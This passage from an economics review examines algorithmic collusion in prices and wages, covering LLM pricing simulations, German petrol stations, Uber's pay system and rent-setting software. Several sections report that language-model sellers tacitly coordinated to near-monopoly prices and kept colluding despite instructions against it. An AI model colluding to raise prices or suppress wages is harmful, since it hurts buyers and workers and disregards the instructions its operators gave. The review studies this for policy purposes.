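| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

When three models competed as sellers, they reached the full monopoly price. When five competed, prices never settled within 1,000 periods, but even the lowest final price averaged well above the competitive level. Each row is based on only ten runs of one model, so the exact shares matter less than the decline beyond three sellers.

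Competing firms may also use different software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested four models from four companies. It assigned them to four sellers in every combination of one, two or four models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. As in the pricing simulations, a profit gain of 100 per cent means perfect collusion.

| Models setting the four prices | Average profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
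|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The figure for GPT is low because its prices drifted to an average of 2.62, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that the sellers lost customers, and not because the sellers competed. Four of the Gemini runs likewise stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller charged in the first period. In both cases, a regulator who looked only at profits would have missed the harm to buyers.

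Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with Gemini tended to settle high because it started high, and the other models then charged slightly less and took more of the profit. In markets they shared, DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and Gemini sellers charged 1.85. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than markets with a single model. Each of the four models was its company's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or nearly so, and stronger models may rank differently.

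Other differences between sellers have had larger effects. When only one of Keppo and colleagues' two models had access to the other's past prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices between 1.51 and 1.58, though 1,000 periods is far too few for Q-learning to adapt. But a larger and a smaller version of the same language model colluded almost as well as two large ones, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

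Language models can also divide a market without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms sold two goods, and each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. Some of this specialisation would be efficient anyway, but it also removes competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Instructions prohibiting collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so a written ban may work for some models and markets but is not dependable.

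### The same model, deployed differently

How a firm sets up a language model to price its product can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of an identical product. In such a market, most standard learning algorithms end up charging little more than cost. Language models that read the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. When the models instead received a summary of their own results every 25 periods and chose the probability of charging each price, prices moved towards the competitive level.

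Bichler and colleagues suggest that a raw list of prices makes a shared high price easy to recognise and maintain. Given a summary instead, the model searches for whatever has recently paid best, and each failed attempt at a high price pushes it towards lower prices. Using summaries is also much cheaper because the firm consults the model less often, which would matter to a platform that sets pay for millions of small jobs.

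Firms have a reason to adopt either version, since both earned more than standard algorithms that learn only from their own profits. Those algorithms earned less because they spend a long time experimenting, while the language model adapts quickly. The advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used rivals' prices to calculate what they would have earned at every other price.

### From prices to wages

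A limited search found no experiments in which people or language models compete as employers. The lack of such experiments matters little for Q-learning, because the equivalence between wages and mark-ups in Dawid and colleagues' model also holds in Werner's market. Suppose 60 workers each add 10 to revenue, refuse to work for less than 6, and all choose the employer that pays most. A wage of 6 leaves the employer 4 per worker, which corresponds to a price of 4 in Werner's market, and a wage of 9 leaves it 1. A Q-learning program receives only its options, past choices and profits, so it would learn the same strategies when setting wages as when setting prices. Two such employers would pay 6.03 on average, and three would pay 7.74.

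But win-stay lose-shift would require an employer to raise pay from 6 to 9 for one period and then cut it again, which is far harder with salaried staff than on a gig platform. The people who drove prices down in the delegation experiment did something similar, alternating between two prices every round. Their behavior therefore gives little reason to expect that people would push salaries up in the same way, although it might apply to gig work.

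People and language models also respond to what a decision is about. A person who sets wages for real workers may care about fairness or worry that underpaid staff will work less hard, and neither concern arises with simulated buyers. A few lines about profitability substantially changed the prices language models set, so the word "wage" could also change the outcome, in either direction.

Opening offers are another likely difference. The sellers' models priced an unnamed product, but a model asked to set a nurse's pay in a particular city could probably estimate what nurses there earn. Rival hospitals that consulted the same model might start from nearly the same figure. If that figure already reflected monopsony power and the models soon stopped experimenting, as Gemini and Claude did, pay could stay low without any threat of retaliation.

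Researchers could easily test the effect of wording by rewriting the sellers' instructions to address employers, while keeping every profit the same. They could then repeat the experiment with simulated workers who take months to change jobs, to see how much the results depend on the labour market itself.

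## Field studies of pricing and pay algorithms run by separate firms

Economists can compare real markets before and after firms adopt pricing or pay software, although they rarely know which firms use which software. The best field evidence that algorithms weaken competition comes from German petrol stations. The main evidence on pay is about individualised pay at one company, Uber, rather than collusion.

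### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013 Germany has required petrol stations to report every price change in real time to a public body, and apps and navigation systems show drivers the prices. Regulators had been worried about high prices and tacit collusion. The rule helps drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets a station's software track rivals' prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt shifts in how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, describe this method in a 2023 summary, also titled *Algorithmic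 Pricing and Competition*.

For each marker, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. For example, an ambitious new manager might buy it and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a station adopts the software but should not otherwise affect its margin. They used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, reasoning that support from headquarters makes it cheaper for each station.

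Adoption raised the margin between retail and wholesale prices by about 15 per cent on average, but the effect depended on local competition.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Up by 30 to 40 per cent |

The last row gives a range because accounts of the same study differ. Clark and Ershov give almost 40 per cent for the version the journal accepted, while MSI's description of Ershov's webinar, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30 per cent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites an older figure from a 2020 draft, a rise of 28 per cent in two-station markets.

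Margins did not rise at lone stations, which counts against two other explanations for the increase elsewhere. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well. The instrument also has a weakness, because a brand that backed new software in 2017 might have changed its pricing policy in the same year. But a general policy of charging more would have raised margins at its lone stations too.

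Comparison groups matter because German petrol margins also change for reasons other than pricing software. Margins across the country rose by about six cents per litre after new fuel-price regulation took effect in April 2026, according to a joint study by ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics. That is more than the 3.2 cents that the petrol researchers attributed to software in two-station markets in a 2021 draft.

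### Whether the stations' software learned to collude

In the 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues report that margins in two-station markets did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

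The petrol stations changed only their response to rivals' price cuts, which is in one respect better evidence of deterrence than the pricing simulations provide. The Q-learning programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested cut their prices after a rival's increase as well as after a cut. But immediate price matching would produce the same pattern as the stations' without any learning, and Shell had already introduced a price-matching policy in 2015.

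The delay is harder to interpret. Frick notes that the stations changed prices about once an hour, so a year gave them fewer than 9,000 periods. Even the fastest programs in Frick's simulations needed several times as many. Commercial software starts by training on past data, which could explain the difference. The delay could also have other causes, such as managers who took a year to trust the software or a vendor that changed its product.

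The method for identifying adopters may also explain part of the result. One of the four markers is how fast a station responds to its competitors. A station that began matching prices more aggressively for some other reason could therefore count as an adopter, and the study would attribute the change in competition to software. Requiring two breaks within a month makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

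It is also unclear whether the stations ran separate systems. Harrington (2024) reports that stations across Germany widely adopted a product from one developer, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used, and they recommend that competition authorities conduct a census. If neighbouring stations used the same vendor, the higher margins might reflect how that vendor designed its product rather than anything independent programs learned about each other.

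Harrington, in *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, proposes a test for whether firms have agreed to adopt a vendor's algorithm. If they have, adopters charge more as more firms adopt it; otherwise, their prices do not depend on how many others adopt. The petrol stations' prices did rise with adoption, but separate programs that had learned to collude would also raise prices only once competing stations were using them, so this pattern does not distinguish an agreement from learned collusion.

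The petrol results are strong evidence that competition weakened where all the stations in a market adopted software, but weaker evidence about the cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats them as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. Clark and Ershov, however, write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software companies.

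### How speed can raise prices without collusion

Pricing software can also raise prices simply because some firms react faster than others. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) examined hourly prices at five major online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, some much more often than others. The faster retailers appeared to use automated rules that responded to competitors' prices.

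The published version of the paper, by Brown and MacKay (2023), shows in a model that simple rules of this kind can raise prices even if every firm pursues only its own profit and nobody colludes. Suppose one retailer changes prices every hour and another once a week. The slower retailer knows its competitor will respond to any price cut almost immediately, so a cut would attract few customers. So it charges more than it otherwise would, and the faster retailer can raise its own price and still be the cheaper of the two.

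This argument requires firms to commit to a pricing rule. A manager might promise to respond to every price cut and then not do it, but Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* points out that firms can commit to a rule in the short run by encoding it in software.

The same mechanism could lower pay. In the duopsony model with e at 0.2, suppose one employer fixes its wage for months at a time, while the other's software always pays whatever is most profitable in response. If the slow employer pays w, the fast one's best response is

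(19.6 + w)/2,

so the software matches half of every raise. This halves the number of workers that the slow employer can attract by paying more, and its most profitable wage falls from 19.6 to 14.4. The fast employer then pays 17.

| | Wage | Workers | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each employer at the Nash wage | 19.6 | 52 | 540.8 |
| Slow employer | 14.4 | 39 | 608.4 |
| Fast employer | 17.0 | 65 | 845.0 |

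Average pay falls to about 16, and both employers earn more. The fast employer's software maximizes only current profit, so its reactions to raises aren't punishment. The slow employer keeps pay low because it correctly expects a quick response to any raise. An observer who saw low wages and fast reactions to raises could easily mistake this for tacit collusion.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, treats higher prices of this kind as a harm distinct from collusion. The distinction matters for policy because a ban on collusion would not apply to a firm that had only bought faster software.

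A difference in pricing speed alone does not explain the petrol results well. Such a difference should raise prices when only one of two stations adopts an algorithm, but Assad and colleagues found no increase in that case. In Brown and MacKay's model, however, prices can also be high when several firms use rules that respond to each other, which is closer to what happened where every station adopted one.

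*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2022 study in which Musolff documented repricing patterns on Amazon's marketplace that were consistent with tacit collusion. Price patterns are suggestive at best, because automated responses to competitors can keep prices high without tacit collusion, as Brown and MacKay show.

### Uber's switch to algorithmic pay

Field research on pay has concentrated on ride-hailing, especially individualised pay. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) takes the idea of price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer according to what they are willing to pay, and applies it to labour. Dubal spent several years doing ethnographic research among on-demand workers who were organising. *The House Always Wins*, Dubal's shorter account for the LPE Project, describes how companies calculate pay from detailed data on each worker, and how workers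 find that pay variable and unpredictable. It also describes how Amazon uses algorithmic bonuses and scorecards to influence how its drivers work.

Interviews can show how workers experience such a system but not how the software sets its offers, and small experiments have the same limitation. Michigan Public (2023) reported that two brothers who drove for Uber opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them, but could only guess why.

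The most detailed statistical evidence comes from Jyotsana Kala's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2025), which studies Uber's 2022 switch in the United States from a rate card to a system called Upfront Pricing. The rate card paid drivers a fixed amount per mile and per minute, while under Upfront Pricing an algorithm sets the pay for each trip. Kala concludes that the switch lowered drivers' average earnings per trip and made pay more individualized, but also made the market more efficient.

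Kala (2026) is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change. The data cover 1.9 million trips that 647 drivers made between January 2021 and June 2025. The drivers shared their records with the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, an academic project. Uber introduced the new system in six states in March 2022 and in 25 more that September, while 15 other states in the sample kept the rate card. Uber does not publish these dates, so Kala relied on drivers' accounts of when the change reached them.

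This staggered introduction allows a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in pay in states that switched and subtracts the change over the same period in states that had not. Kala also adjusted for the distance, duration, time and place of each trip and for lasting differences between drivers.

| Outcome per trip | Sample average | Estimated effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|
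| Driver's base pay | $16.22 | $0.69 to $1 lower |
| Passenger's fare | $25.74 | $2.60 to $2.88 lower |
| Driver's wait between trips | 17.4 minutes | About 1.6 minutes shorter |

The fall in base pay, which excludes tips, bonuses and surge payments, is the least certain of the three results. Kala's simplest estimate is a loss of 76 cents, with a standard error of 63 cents, so the data are also compatible with no loss. A method designed for staggered changes gives a loss of 69 cents. The estimated effect was slightly positive in the first year before turning negative. The draft's conclusion gives a loss of $2.41, which does not match its tables.

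Drivers who rejected fewer trips appear to have lost more. In the version of the analysis that lets the loss vary with the rejection rate, a driver who accepted every offer lost $1.27 per trip, and one with the average rejection rate of 26 per cent lost about $1. A driver who completed 130 trips a month lost roughly another $14 a month if their rejection rate was ten percentage points lower. These estimates reach only the weakest conventional level of statistical significance.

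Hourly pay can fall proportionally less than pay per trip if drivers also wait less between trips. On the sample averages, a driver earned about $28.90 in base pay for each hour of driving and waiting. Losing $1 but waiting 1.6 minutes less for each trip would reduce that to about $28.50, a fall of between 1 and 2 per cent. Kala's comparison of raw trends is less favourable to Uber, because hourly earnings fell at first in the places that switched and then levelled off, while they kept rising elsewhere.

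Passengers' fares seem to have fallen by more than drivers' pay. If both estimates are right, Uber did not keep what drivers lost on each trip, although it could still have gained from more trips. Kala reports that choosier drivers joined after the change, which would have helped the market grow.

### Did Uber learn what each driver would accept?

Kala argues that Uber's algorithm learned from drivers' past decisions how little each would work for. After the switch, pay differences between drivers on comparable trips widened in the states that dropped the rate card, but not in those that kept it. Rejection rates also became a better predictor of pay. In the states that switched, drivers who rejected more offers earned more on comparable trips, but there was no such relationship in the other states.

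However, besides changing the pay formula, the switch from the rate card to Upfront Pricing let drivers see a trip's destination and pay before deciding whether to take it. Drivers who are willing to turn down offers can now pick the trips that pay well for their length, leaving the rest to drivers who accept everything. Selective drivers would then do better, and differences between drivers would widen, even if Uber offered everyone the same pay for the same trip.

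Kala's data can't separate these explanations because they contain only completed trips, not rejected offers. The rejection rates are also averages over each driver's most recent three months, so for many drivers they were measured after the switch and may partly result from it. Kala estimated what the rates would have been without the switch and repeated the analysis. The relationship kept the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

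Other studies of drivers support the finding on earnings more than the finding on learning. Binns and colleagues (2025), whom Kala cites, followed Uber drivers in the United Kingdom and found that their earnings fell when Uber adopted algorithmic pay. Fisher, whom Kala also cites, fits an economic model to Uber data and estimates that the company's market power lowers drivers' earnings by about 15 per cent. *Driving the Drivers*, an earlier study of a ride-hailing platform, examines how algorithmic pay affects drivers' behaviour and welfare. None of these studies establishes whether Uber's software predicts the lowest offer each driver will take, and Uber does not tell drivers how the software works.

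### One company's power over its drivers

Even if Kala's explanation is right, it does not involve collusion, because Kala's model has only one platform, one driver and two trips.

Suppose a passenger pays $20 for each trip. Some drivers would accept as little as $10 and the others need $15, but Uber can't tell them apart. If more than half of drivers would accept $10, Uber earns more by using the first trip to find out who they are than by paying everyone $15. With a discount factor of 0.9, it offers $14.50 for the first trip. A driver who needs $15 refuses. A driver who would work for $10 accepts, because holding out for $15 on the second trip would gain $5, which is worth $4.50 today, no more than the gain from accepting now. Uber then offers $10 to the driver who accepted and $15 to the one who refused.

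Average pay falls between the two trips, and the less selective driver loses most, as in Kala's data. Drivers can best protect their pay by rejecting some good offers early, which makes the algorithm's inference less reliable. Drivers who think only about the current trip would accept $10 immediately, so Uber could identify them at less cost.

Uber needs some power over pay for this to work, because a driver with an equally good offer from Lyft would not accept $10. But Lyft doesn't have to keep its pay low as well, and Kala's data don't show whether it did, because they record whether a driver also worked for Lyft but not what Lyft offered. Pay at Uber could have fallen while the two companies competed as before, or while they competed harder for passengers by cutting fares.

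### A wage version of the petrol study

To look for collusion between employers, economists would need to compare local labour markets as Assad and colleagues compared petrol markets. They would compare markets where one employer uses pay-setting software and has no close competitor with markets where two employers compete and one or both use it. The main explanations for lower pay predict different results for these markets.

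| Explanation | One employer, which adopts | Two employers, one adopts | Two employers, both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualised pay | Can fall | Can fall at the adopter | Can fall at both |
| Faster responses | No change | Can fall at both | Can fall if the systems respond to each other |
| Learned collusion | No change | No change | Falls, probably after a delay |
| Coordination through a vendor | No change | No change | Falls if both use the same vendor |

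Field studies of pay algorithms first need data on what each employer offers. German petrol stations must report every price to a public body, but most employers do not have to report what they offer. The closest equivalent for ride-hailing is in New York City, which requires companies such as Uber and Lyft to submit details of every trip each month, including fares and drivers' pay. Uber alone accounts for about 15 million trips a month there. However, the records do not show which trips were made by the same driver, and they cover only one city, which provides few separate markets to compare.

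Data on completed trips alone would not be enough, for the same reason as in Kala's study. Economists would also need the offers workers rejected, preferably with several workers' offers for the same job at the same moment. They could then tell whether an employer had lowered pay for everyone or had started tailoring offers to individuals.

Researchers would also have to establish when each employer adopted the software. They could adapt the petrol method by looking for breaks in how often an employer changes pay, how fast it responds to a competitor's raise, and how strongly its pay reacts to local demand. The change should be easier to detect on platforms that used a rate card, because distance and duration would stop predicting pay so closely. Dates from employers or vendors would be better, because a faster response to competitors may be part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

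Local overlap is harder to define for workers than for petrol stations. Two hospitals in the same town may compete for nurses but hardly at all for accountants, and two delivery apps compete only for couriers who would consider using both. Records of workers moving between employers, or switching between apps during a shift, would show which employers compete for the same workers. A study could also check whether pay fell less for workers with a second app available. That result would point towards one employer's power over workers who lack alternatives.

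The petrol researchers' instrument worked because a few brands ran thousands of stations in different local markets. Retail or hospital chains that choose payroll software centrally could offer a similar instrument, as long as a chain did not change its general pay policy at the same time. Ride-hailing is less suitable because many places have only two large platforms, and when a company adopts a pay algorithm across a whole state, the effect is hard to separate from that of its other changes there.

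Researchers would also need to know what workers' labour was worth. A petrol station's margin is easy to calculate because wholesale prices are known, but an employer rarely knows exactly how much revenue one nurse or cashier adds. Ride-hailing is simpler, since each trip has a fare. Recording fares as well as pay would show whether platforms kept the savings from lower pay or passed them on to passengers.

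Finally, the data should identify the vendor of each employer's software, which the petrol study could not do. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) shows why this is useful. In an electricity market where several companies supply bidding software, bids made with the same provider's software moved together more closely than bids made with different providers' software. The gap widened after a reform in July 2025 gave bidders better information about the market.

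With these data, economists could look for the wage equivalent of the petrol station findings. If two competing employers' software had learned to collude, each employer would probably match the other's raises at once but follow its cuts no faster than before. Pay would fall only where both employers had adopted the software. The records would need to cover well over a year after adoption, since a shorter study of the petrol stations would have found no rise in margins.

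## When employers share a pay-setting vendor

Employers that compete for the same workers often buy pay data or advice from the same company. This can make their wages more similar, and perhaps hold them down, even if no algorithm learns to collude. In the best evidence on pay, a salary benchmarking tool made pay more uniform but did not lower it on average. The best evidence that a shared vendor can weaken competition comes from rent-setting software.

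### How shared software can align pay

A hospital knows what it pays its own nurses and roughly what its rivals advertise, but a vendor that serves all of them may hold every payroll, including confidential raises and bonuses. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, argues that this information would make such a company unusually good at running a cartel because it could adjust the collusive price as conditions changed, check almost perfectly whether clients complied, and threaten to cut off those that did not.

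Employers that use the same vendor also share its software's mistakes. The statistical error that Wu and Zeevi studied among separate sellers is more likely when one program sets wages for two competing employers. If the program tested a pay cut at two competing warehouses in the same week, it would underestimate how many workers either warehouse would lose if only that warehouse cut pay. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that competing firms may end up charging more than the competitive price just because they use the same distributor's learning algorithm, which tends to set similar prices in the same situations.

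A vendor that supplies only information could still help employers' separate algorithms collude. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, simulated Q-learning sellers that received demand information from a common third party. When the sellers put a high weight on future profits, they kept prices above the competitive level and did not change them as demand rose and fell.

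The main risk in underpaying is that a rival will offer more. This risk looks smaller to a manager who knows that rivals use the same tool and mostly follow its advice. Pay can fall even if managers don't follow the advice exactly. If the competitive wage is $20, the software recommends $17.50, and every manager sets pay halfway between the two, pay falls to $18.75.

### When a vendor profits from low wages

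A vendor earns its money by selling software, so it designs the software to maximise what clients will pay for it. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, modelled a vendor whose software tracks changes in demand that its clients cannot follow themselves. Harrington found that, provided firms decide independently whether to buy, the vendor would not build in high prices, even though it knows that its algorithm will compete against itself.

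The reasoning carries over to wages if the employer's margin takes the place of the price. Suppose many employers compete for workers who each add $25 an hour, and each employer attracts

2w − W − 10

workers, where w is its own wage and W is the average wage at its rivals. The Nash wage is $20, at which each employer has ten workers and earns $50 an hour. Their joint profit is highest at $17.50, where each has 7.5 workers and earns $56.25.

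If the software recommends $17.50 and every other employer follows it, an employer without the software can pay about $19.38, attract 11.25 workers and earn $63.28. The low recommendation raises its users' profits, but it raises the profits of an employer without the software even more. Employers would therefore pay less for software that held wages down, and the vendor does best by leaving average pay at $20.

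An agreement among the employers reverses this. If they have agreed that either all or none of them will adopt the software, each compares $56.25 with the $50 it would earn if nobody adopted. Low wages now make the software more valuable, so the vendor gains by acting as a cartel manager. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, works out what happens when only some firms adopt. In the wage example, his formulas give the following average hourly pay.

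| Share of employers that adopt | Adopters, no agreement | Adopters, with an agreement | Non-adopters, with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $20.00 | $19.64 | $19.97 |
| 50% | $20.00 | $19.15 | $19.88 |
| 75% | $20.00 | $18.47 | $19.69 |
| 100% | $20.00 | $17.50 | – |

Pay falls as more employers join the agreement because fewer are left to outbid them. It also falls slightly at other employers, which face weaker competition for staff.

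Workers can lose even without an agreement between employers. The vendor's software accounts for how its clients' wages affect each other, so it changes pay more sharply than the clients would on their own. If three more people became available to each employer at any given wage, employers that had all designed their own software would cut pay by $1, while the vendor's software would cut it by $1.50. The vendor's software would also raise pay by more when workers were scarce. Average pay would stay at $20, but the deepest cuts would come when the most people were working.

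These early models assume that clients always follow the software. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) lets clients override the software and lets the vendor cut off any that do. The vendor still does not raise the average markup. If clients care enough about future profits, the threat of losing the service makes them follow almost the same recommendations as if they had no choice.

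The same threat could support an agreement to hold pay down. In the example, an employer gains about $7 an hour by abandoning the $17.50 wage, so it would stay if leaving also meant losing forecasts worth more than that. Harrington concludes that a useful service gives a vendor a legitimate reason to exist but also makes it better able to sustain collusion, which is awkward for regulators.

The result that independent clients are safe depends on strong assumptions, including that there is only one vendor and that clients know how its algorithm works. Real vendors keep this secret. An employer that judged the software only by whether its profits rose after adoption might pay more for a tool that weakened competition. Harrington accepts in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025) that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive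 level without its clients' support or knowledge. Harrington also discloses having worked for a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel-pricing software, though no client of Harrington's funded or reviewed the research.

### Collusion or a better forecast?

The table shows the wage version of Harrington's adoption test, discussed earlier for petrol stations. It also adds a second sign of an agreement, that adopters pay less on average than non-adopters. Software that only forecasts well changes the timing of rises and falls in pay, but in these models it doesn't change average pay.

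But adoption may also depend on local conditions. If struggling employers were the most likely to buy the software, pay would be lower where adoption was higher even if the software had no effect. Harrington therefore also proposes auditing the algorithm to see whether a higher adoption rate makes it recommend higher prices across a large share of demand conditions. For wages, auditors would check whether higher adoption makes it recommend lower pay.

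Competitors sending confidential data to one vendor is weaker evidence. An employer can gain from a vendor's expertise even if none of its rivals subscribe, so it has a reason to share its payroll data whatever they do.

### A benchmarking tool that did not lower average pay

*What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) provides the main evidence on pay. It studies a website that the largest American payroll company introduced for its clients. Users could look up a job title, such as accountant, and see the median salary and other statistics calculated from the company's payroll records. The company serves about 650,000 organisations with 20 million workers.

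Cullen and colleagues compared 586 firms that gained access with 1,419 similar firms that did not, using new hires between January 2017 and March 2020. The payroll company told them that the timing of access was largely arbitrary because it depended on the order in which sales staff approached clients. The researchers also knew which jobs each firm had looked up, so they could use difference-in-differences to compare those jobs both with other jobs at the same firms and with jobs at firms without access.

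Before firms had the tool, starting salaries in the jobs they later looked up differed from the benchmark median by an average of 19.8 per cent. After they got it, the gap fell by a quarter, to 14.9 per cent. The gap had been stable before firms got access, dropped over the next three months and then stayed at the lower level. Firms that would have paid less than the median raised their offers, and those that would have paid more lowered them.

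| Outcome for new hires | Compared with other jobs at the same firms | Compared with firms without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between salary and benchmark | 5.0 points smaller | 6.2 points smaller |
| Average salary, all jobs | 0.2% lower, not significant | 1.7% higher, not significant |
| Average salary, low-skill jobs | 5.0% higher | 6.7% higher |
| Low-skill staff still there after a year | 6.6 points higher, not significant | 6.8 points higher |

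If firms had used the benchmark to hold wages down, average pay should have fallen. Both estimates for all jobs are precise enough to make a fall of much more than 1.5 per cent unlikely. The strongest evidence against wage suppression comes from low-skill jobs, where employers regard workers as more interchangeable and try harder to match the market rate. The gap between salary and benchmark shrank by 40 per cent in these jobs, but pay rose. The firms may have recovered some of the cost because staff stayed longer.

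Average pay barely changed while low-skill pay rose, so pay in high-skill jobs was probably flat or slightly lower. People whom a firm would otherwise have paid above the median also tended to receive less.

Cullen and colleagues explain the results with a model in which firms are unsure what others pay. A firm that underestimates the market offers too little and may fail to fill the job. When every firm can see the benchmark, average pay rises because others' low offers no longer let some firms hire cheaply. But the model has many firms and no monopsony power, so it cannot show how a benchmark would affect pay where a few employers already had power over wages.

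The comparison between firms has a similar limit. It mostly measures what happens when one firm learns more about the market, and 586 firms across the United States would rarely have been each other's main competitors for staff. To coordinate, competing employers would have to use the tool and expect each other to follow it. If they did, its effects could also spread to firms without access, and comparing firms with and without access would miss part of the change.

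Benchmarks could also become circular if most employers in a market followed them. Suppose ten hospitals pay nurses between $36 and $44 an hour and all move to the median of $40. The next benchmark will be $40 even if nurses have become more valuable. Pay would rise only when some hospital had a reason to depart from the benchmark. A study of a newly introduced tool would not capture this circularity.

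For these reasons, the results may not apply to software that uses live payroll data and recommends a wage for each shift. Such software could reveal a rival's raise within days and move several employers' wages together. The payroll company's tool showed statistics to users who looked them up, and those users decided what to pay.

### Evidence from rents

Rent-setting software is closer to the worrying case. RealPage collected detailed data on rents and occupancy from competing landlords and recommended prices to them, and its software later led to a federal lawsuit and a settlement. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied RealPage's YieldStar and a second product, LRO, in 50 American metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. They used sources such as press releases and social media profiles to identify which property managers used each product.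 By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used pricing software.

The software made rents more responsive to the market. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used it charged less and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. Coordination might explain the pattern in the recovery but not the one in the recession, which is good evidence that the software did improve pricing.

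Coordination should be easier to see where many competitors use the same product. Among buildings that used the software, rents were higher and occupancy was lower where more neighbours used the same product. Neighbours' use of the other product had no significant effect. If the software only responded better to demand, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. Changes in costs could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how renters in ten cities chose between buildings, and calculated the markups that competition and coordination would each imply.

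Data from before RealPage bought LRO in 2017 fitted joint profit maximisation among users of the same product better than competition. The same data showed no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. For the merged company, the test was inconclusive, possibly because RealPage did not immediately integrate the two systems. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment. Across 4.2 million apartments, this comes to about $1.26 billion a year, compared with $1.5 billion in their draft.

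The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to separate coordination from the software's other effects. Its much higher estimate was $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

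Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue on PYMNTS that limited capacity can explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is small. When apartments are nearly full, a landlord who raises rents loses few tenants to rivals because the rivals have little space for them. Landlords then have little competition to remove by coordinating. Employers may likewise gain little by coordinating when they have few vacancies, but would gain more when they are short of staff.

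Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the algorithms, and they stress that they use "coordination" to describe a pattern of markups, whatever its cause or legality. Part of the effect might come from shared information, because firms that know more about the market may set different prices even when each maximises only its own profit. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a way to separate this from collusion.

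The same approach could work for wages, although the signs would differ. If a shared vendor coordinated pay, its clients should pay less and employ fewer people as more of their rivals subscribed. If its software only responded better to the market, pay and employment should move in opposite directions, because a client whose rivals had all raised pay would have to pay more and would still attract fewer people. A local fall in productivity could also lower both pay and employment, so researchers would again need to estimate how workers choose between employers.

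### Advice that users can reject

Vendors often point out that their recommendations are not binding. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, tested how much this matters in laboratory markets like Werner's, with three human sellers. Prices ranged from 1, the competitive price, to 10, the collusive one. In some markets, all three sellers received the same recommendation before each round and knew it was designed to maximise their profits without favouring any of them.

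One algorithm recommended a price of 10 until somebody charged less, then 1 for three rounds as a punishment, and then 10 again. Each seller would have maximised its profit by following it as long as the others did too. The other algorithm punished more gently. If the sellers had charged different prices, it recommended the lowest price for the next round, and once their prices matched, it went back to 10.

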